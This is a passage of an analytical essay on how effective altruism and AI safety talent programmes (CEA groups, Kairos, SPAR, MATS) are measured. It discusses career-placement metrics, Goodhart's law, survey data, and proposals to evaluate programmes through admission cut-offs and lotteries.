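The claim about how funders judged organisers is the best supported, because Besceli ran the process and CEA documented it. In October 2018 CEA explained that it would judge grants mainly by members' career trajectories, though it hoped groups would not optimise for this. Grantees submitted case studies, and CEA multiplied the expected value of each career change by the share due to the group. Dalton (2020) reported in *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* that CEA had funded 20 groups and assessed 86 case studies from the year before. Besceli said at the time that the accepted careers included an economics PhD at a top university and a job at Facebook's AI research lab, and that he expected most to be outside EA organisations.

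Still, organisers chose which cases to submit. EA Philippines, for example, sent CEA the stories of the 12 members it thought best showed the group's impact. If an organiser pushed ten people towards AI policy and two did well, those two would make good case studies, and CEA might never hear about the other eight. Besceli compares the organisers to a university careers adviser whose job depends on students entering particular professions. He now calls the method a mistake, but says it is hard to tell what effect it had. He believes, but isn't sure, that the practice is still common.

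The funder also has to decide which jobs count as successes, and people disagree about whether a job at the AI company Anthropic should. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that the rest of EA might end up mainly as a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic. He thought this would be mostly bad, and saw it as another reason not to judge student groups by career placements. Another commenter answered that Anthropic jobs are a tiny share of the jobs 80,000 Hours recommends.

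Besceli offers no measurements for his claim that growth strengthens selection, but a hypothetical example shows how it could. Suppose an organiser needs two hours to engage a student who already agrees with EA and eight hours to engage one with serious doubts. In 40 hours, the organiser can engage four of each. If the target rises from eight people to eleven and the hours stay the same, the organiser can engage at most three doubters, alongside eight who agree. Without anyone deciding to exclude them, doubters fall from half the group to about a quarter.

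This pressure depends on where growth comes from. An organiser who reaches a larger audience may find more people of both kinds, and moving a conference to New York doesn't obviously favour people who agree. McCurdy cited a study suggesting that New York University students who were sympathetic to EA outnumbered those who were both sympathetic and familiar with it by more than five to one. If that is right, CEA can grow a great deal without persuading anyone to change their principles. But it could still lose the students Besceli is worried about, who accept the principles but doubt the usual conclusions.

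Besceli thinks engagement targets distort less than career-change targets, so CEA's plan to focus on the later tiers from 2027 would move it towards the measure he trusts least. CEA has a good reason for the move, since a job is more directly connected to doing good than a click is. But the more directly a target measures people's career choices, the more organisers gain by influencing those choices.

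### What CEA and other readers replied

McCurdy agreed that EA should remain a question, but said that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". She wanted metrics partly to check that people were acting, and accepted that Goodhart's law poses some risk for all metrics. She also asked for evidence of where CEA was harming the community. CEA is better placed than Besceli to collect this evidence, because it supports the groups and could ask them to survey people who leave.

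CEA has safeguards to protect the quality of its programmes. Li and colleagues report that it kept the admissions standard for EA Global, and that average satisfaction rose at all three of that year's conferences. CEA also tracks what attendees say they did afterwards, and it held off advertising its online list of opportunities because the service wasn't ready. None of these safeguards would show whether people who disagree are leaving. Besceli credits CEA for its criticism contest and for welcoming people with different priorities, though he regards these as patches on a system that pushes the other way.

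In the comments on Besceli's post, Tristan Katz, who is involved with EA in Switzerland, argued that organisers can teach answers and still encourage people to question them, as science teachers do when they explain how a cell works. Asked whether EA's answers were really that secure, he suggested economics or conservation biology as a closer comparison. Another commenter said the arguments for catastrophic risk from AI fell far short of the standard of economics, and that economists vigorously disputed them.

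Katz's comparison is a good answer to people who think organisers should hide their conclusions, but a weaker answer to the complaint about grants, because a biology teacher doesn't usually lose their salary when too few pupils become biologists. Katz also said that Swiss groups ask newcomers to do their own cause prioritisation. An organiser in Lund, Sweden, said that their group had not focused narrowly on career changes, "regardless of what would make CEA fund us more". These are impressions from two places, and Besceli's are from his own circle, but they show that some organisers resist the funding incentive.

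The philosopher Richard Chappell argued that if EA is working well, missing out on growth would be extremely bad, because fewer people would give money or work on neglected problems. He agrees with Besceli that growth is good only if EA is working well, but they differ on whether it is, and Chappell describes his own optimism as a personal view. CEA's growth figures can't settle the disagreement, because they would rise in much the same way whether newcomers were thinking for themselves or only learning what to say.

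### What the satisfaction surveys show

Besceli also believes that EA is "dying" as a community, and that many experienced members have drifted away. Most of his evidence is personal. He knows no long-standing EAs who belong to a local group. He also cites a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70 per cent of respondents called EA an ideology, but the poll was open to anyone. Arden Koehler, who has also been involved in EA for a long time, had the opposite impression. She said people like her still work on important problems and discuss them with friends, even if they don't go to local groups.

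James Herbert of EA Netherlands suggested looking at the 2024 EA Survey. Average satisfaction with the community had barely changed, at 7.11 out of 10 compared with 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020. It had dipped between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, though. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports an average of 6.77 around the turn of 2024. The 2024 EA Survey supports Besceli on one point, since people who joined before 2010 averaged 6.25, while those who joined in 2024 averaged 7.55. The true gap may be wider, because the least satisfied early members have probably left and no longer answer surveys.

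The survey also offers some evidence on selection for agreement. Respondents who gave AI risk a higher priority tended to be more satisfied with the community, as Besceli would expect. But respondents' priorities made little difference to whether they expected to be involved in three years, which suggests that those who disagree are not about to leave in large numbers. Neither result covers people who had already left.

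The growth strategy cannot be judged from any of these figures, because CEA adopted it after most of the period they cover. Even a later survey could mislead, since a group's average satisfaction may rise when its critics leave. In 2026 CEA also changed the grants that Besceli used to run. It began moving their evaluation to EA Funds, its grantmaking arm, and ended most other support for grantees, including regular check-ins. CEA expects organisers to have less contact with the people who evaluate their work and less insight into how those evaluators decide. Evaluators could then rely more on the results that organisers choose to report.

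## AI safety university groups and research quality

AI safety groups adopted the general structure of the EA funnel but gave it a more specific goal, a full-time job in the field. A student usually starts in a weekly reading group and may then attend a multi-day workshop. The next step is a mentored research project, perhaps through SPAR (a part-time remote programme) or MATS (a more selective fellowship).

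### From the reading group to the research project

In the spring of 2022, at least nine university groups ran the same introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals. Each week, students did two and a half hours of reading and exercises, then discussed them in groups of four to six. The Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment grew within three months from about 15 students who read papers together into two large organisations. Their organisers later thought they had put too much effort into introductory courses and too little into engineering and advanced reading.

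Organisers disagreed in 2022 about whether discussion groups were the right format. One argued that a club was hard to sustain when fewer than 1 per cent of its members would find jobs in the field, and wanted to recruit directly for those jobs instead. Another proposed copying ML @ Berkeley, a machine learning club that admitted about 7 per cent of applicants and whose 50 members each spent 15 hours a week on projects and courses. Organisers in Oxford already ran research projects, but made students take the reading course first because they feared that offering research experience straight away would attract people who mainly wanted to make AI more capable.

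Two students founded a group at the University of British Columbia, hoping to get one to three people excited about AI safety. Lucy and Josh report in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that about 50 people joined the group's programmes in the first year. At the first and last sessions of the technical course, participants rated how much they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The mean rating rose from 3.41 to 3.69, and the median stayed at 3.5.

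Even that small rise may not reflect any change of mind, since 22 people answered the first time and only 16 the last. If the six missing people had averaged about 2.7 at the start, the mean would have risen by the same amount without anyone changing their plans. Still, the founders know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and believe the group influenced at least some of them.

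Few of the students went on to do research. When the group offered an optional project during reading break, nobody did one, and a one-day project event just before exams drew two people. The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* reports similar trouble. The initiative started six research projects and expected two to produce something publishable. Of about 40 people who took its intensive technical courses, only two still worked with the initiative.

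More than 15 members of Georgia Tech's AI safety group won paid fellowships or full-time jobs, a figure the group puts first in its report. Almost all of them had shown an interest in AI safety early on, so the group advises others to look for such people and give them a lot of an organiser's time. One organiser had dinner with a student called Parv, who joined the team within a week or so, went on to a fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models.

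A very keen student might have entered the field without a group, though perhaps later. A University of Chicago organiser estimates in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that a first research project saves a beginner about a year on a path that still takes three or more years. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* advises groups to favour graduate students and skilled researchers, who could make a difference within two or three years.

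### Kairos and the count of placements

Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024, supports university groups through its Pathfinder programme and also runs SPAR. Kairos (2026) announced that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. SPAR had received 6,000 applications in its latest round, compared with 2,400 six months earlier. A larger share of the applications were weak, but the number of strong ones had also risen. Kairos also funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students to start groups at American universities. Only 37 of the top 100 American universities have a group.

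As evidence of its results, Kairos cites about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after attending its programmes. It had an AI agent look up everyone in its records and identify those who now work in the field. Staff then checked each person and decided whether the employer was committed enough to AI safety to count.

Job placements now play the role that the count of highly engaged EAs once played at CEA. They are easier to verify, because an outsider can confirm that someone has a job but not that they care impartially about others. But they share the weaknesses of a yes-or-no count, and Goodhart's law and Besceli's objection to career metrics also apply.

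Kairos calls its figure of 80 conservative, and the agent may well have missed people. But Kairos doesn't say how many people were in its records, so nobody can work out a success rate.

The count also doesn't show how many of the 80 would have found such jobs anyway. Kairos credits its programmes with a large share, because it reaches people early, many of them had used no other organisation's programmes, and it surveys participants before and after. That is decent evidence that Kairos played a part in these careers, but someone keen enough to apply to Kairos might have applied elsewhere if it hadn't existed.

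Kairos now estimates that its most promising participants start to have an impact within five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. This change is one reason it is putting more money into university groups. The new estimate covers roughly the top 10 per cent of people in SPAR and the top 30 per cent in Pathfinder, so it doesn't contradict the Chicago organiser's figure of three years for a beginner.

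Fast growth can also make these times look shorter than they are. Suppose a programme took 100 people two years ago and 500 people six months ago. In each intake, 10 per cent eventually get jobs, half after six months and half after two years. So far, ten people from the first intake and 25 from the second have found jobs, taking just under nine months on average. Once the other 25 have found jobs, the average will be 15 months. Kairos may have allowed for this, but it doesn't explain how it made the estimate.

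### Mentors and research agendas

A job offer is some evidence of ability, since employers presumably look at an applicant's work. It doesn't show whether the employer is working on the right problem, or whether the new researcher could tell if it wasn't. Some programmes also report research output. Anthropic says that over 65 per cent of the more than 200 people in its fellowship have published work from it. Publication lets other people judge the research, although it doesn't ensure that the research is good.

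Research quality also depends on good supervision. Weronika Żurek's review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, lists senior mentors among the people the field lacks, and estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Kairos plans to hire research managers to help SPAR's newer and less experienced mentors, which suggests that SPAR already depends on such mentors.

Newcomers may also adopt the field's current agendas without evaluating them. A former MATS participant recalled that a third to a half of the projects in one cohort were in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The participant thought the field would have suffered if strong engineers had kept joining that work because a few senior researchers endorsed it. MATS later moved away from mechanistic interpretability, which raised the participant's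 opinion of the programme.

A researcher who used to draw up plans for the pipeline made a related argument from a theorem by Scott Page, who studies collective intelligence. When people estimate a number, the squared error of their average equals the average of their squared errors minus the variance of their estimates. If the true answer is 50 and two people guess 40 and 60, each is wrong by 10 but their average is exactly right. If both guess 60, each is still wrong by 10, and so is their average. A programme that teaches everyone the same view can therefore make a field's joint judgement worse even if no individual's judgement gets worse. The theorem applies better to forecasts than to research, where one successful project can make up for many failures.

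### What MATS participants understand

In late 2025 Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, argued that AI safety undervalued people who found organisations and train others. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that the typical MATS participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. By the end of the programme, he wrote, half the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk" (a threat to humanity's survival).

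Kidd disagreed. MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, while mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had risen. He agreed that participants now probably spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, but considered this an improvement.

The lower admission rate isn't conclusive, because it depends on who applies. Suppose a programme once took 30 of 90 applicants, all of whom had followed the field for years. It now takes 100 of 2,300, of whom only 200 know the field well, and it selects on coding skill alone. If those 200 code no better than the rest, about nine of them get in. The admission rate has fallen from 33 to 4.3 per cent, and the share of participants who know the field from 100 to 9 per cent. Habryka made a similar point, and Kidd said he had not meant the rate as proof by itself.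 Kidd's other figures are better evidence, though more of participants' skill than of their understanding.

Someone who had attended two cohorts a few years apart thought Habryka was partly right. Some people they met in the later cohort seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though most participants were very concerned about it. They suggested asking applicants a few basic questions, to be answered without the internet or an AI model, and repeating the test at the end of the programme to check whether Habryka's "half" was accurate.

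Other commenters disagreed about how much such understanding matters. One said that senior researchers have more good ideas than time, so the field mainly needs people who can run complicated experiments, which does not require worrying about extinction. Another replied that people who understood the danger would be much less likely to take jobs making AI more powerful. A mentor with one project to finish has reason to choose the better engineer, but a programme that hopes to influence careers also has reason to care about understanding. MATS leaves the choice mostly to mentors. According to Żurek's review, MATS reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety.

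A reader of Kairos's announcement pointed out that even safety work might help AI companies move faster. If the companies need one safety researcher for every nine people who make their models more powerful, a programme that trains equal numbers of both is supplying the safety researchers they are short of. A student organiser replied that safety is so neglected that training equal numbers would probably still be worthwhile, and thought Kairos's actual ratio was much better. They disagree about whether more safety research mainly makes AI safer or mainly removes an obstacle to building it, and counting placements cannot distinguish between the two.

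### Whether the field needs more researchers

Christopher Clay, who had spent six months applying unsuccessfully for fellowships, argued in 2025 that the pipeline was producing too many researchers and too few people for other work. He knew of more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships. Only three were for non-researchers, and none of these accepted more than 2 per cent of applicants. Yet a survey of 25 EA leaders had found that leadership, policy expertise and media skills were the most valuable skills to recruit for. A research fellowship that takes the top 5 per cent would turn away someone at the 94th percentile in research, who might be at the 99th in advocacy.

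A commenter experienced in hiring said that researchers can learn to manage people, but managers without technical training can't easily learn to set research priorities. That is a good reason to want researchers in some senior posts, but it doesn't apply to roles such as press officer. Kairos came to a view like Clay's in April 2026, when it argued that the field now lacked generalists more than researchers. It has since started a residency for generalists, though SPAR, its research programme, still expects to take well over 500 people in its current round.

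### The case for paying for the pipeline

Kairos assumes that a small number of people will do most of the good, so it concentrates on its strongest participants. If the assumption is right, a programme can succeed with many mediocre graduates as long as it finds the two or three who will lead the field. But strict selection could exclude these future leaders. One commenter suspected that the early MATS cohorts were a little weaker on average but more varied, and therefore produced more people at the very top.

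Coefficient Giving's team for this kind of work gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The main argument for the work, as one team member put it, is that someone who persuades an equally able friend to join the field nearly doubles their lifetime impact. The gain is smaller if the friend would have joined later anyway. Bringing a person in one year early adds 2.5 per cent to a 40-year career. If only the next five years matter, because very powerful AI will arrive by then, the same year adds 20 per cent. People who expect such AI soon can therefore value a programme that mostly brings people in earlier. Kidd describes this as the main aim of MATS.

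In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Sixty per cent named something it funded among the four main influences on their careers, and 25 per cent named a university group, the most common answer. Some of the funded organisations helped choose whom to survey, and respondents knew that a funder was asking. Like the funder's 2020 survey, the 2023 survey covered mostly success stories.

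Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, said MATS had helped to produce a huge amount of AI safety research that he was glad existed. This is only one person's judgement, but it bears more directly on research quality than a survey of career influences does.

### Testing programmes at the admission cut-off

In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's training programmes, including MATS, SPAR and Pathfinder. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave its full cost per result. Clay had already compiled career data on more than 600 fellows, but *Where do AI safety fellows go?* lists as open questions how many stay in the field and how many would have entered it anyway.

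MATS publishes more than most, but relies on its alumni's own reports. MATS (2026) treats its alumni survey as an upper bound on its impact, because engaged and successful people are more likely to reply. The auditor noted that 30 per cent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have entered the field by another route. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail but had not published its findings. ML4Good, another training programme, responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment and said it would try to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

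The auditor recommended regression discontinuity, which compares applicants who scored just above an admission cut-off with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, so a jump in later success at the cut-off is probably the programme's effect. Programmes could do this with old application scores, without changing how they admit applicants.

Comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off works less well when the cut-off doesn't decide who gets in. In 2026 MATS used scores to send about 600 of its 2,200 applicants to a final stage, where about 120 received offers. Those who passed the cut-off had a 20 per cent chance of a place on average, and presumably less if they only just passed. If attending MATS raised a person's chance of a safety job by ten percentage points, the jump at the cut-off would be less than two points, too small to detect among a few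 hundred people.

A lottery among borderline applicants, like the one a reader suggested to CEA in 2021, would give a clearer answer. Suppose that 18 months after the draw 50 per cent of the winners work in AI safety, compared with 35 per cent of the losers. The programme has then raised these applicants' chances by 15 percentage points, apart from luck in the draw. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

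(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 166.

MATS has only about 120 places, so it would need to hold the lottery over several rounds. SPAR could hold it in one round, if its mentors agreed, by filling about 170 of its 500 or more places from 340 borderline applicants. Kidd doubts that MATS mentors would agree, since they volunteer their time and want to work only with the best applicants. He also thinks the field has too little time to risk a weaker cohort, although a lottery among applicants of nearly equal promise should weaken it only slightly.

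An organiser at ML4Good made the stronger objection that the programme exists mainly for its three or so best participants, who would never be in the lottery. The auditor answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither had data on this. A lottery would still help a funder decide whether to pay for more places, because those places would go to borderline applicants.

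If the lottery tracked only jobs, it would not measure research quality. Kidd suggested that a panel of experts could assess the research that participants had done by the end of a programme. The panel could also rate later work by the applicants who lost the draw, without knowing who had won. These ratings would still not show whether someone equally good would otherwise have filled the same job. To find that out, evaluators would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead.
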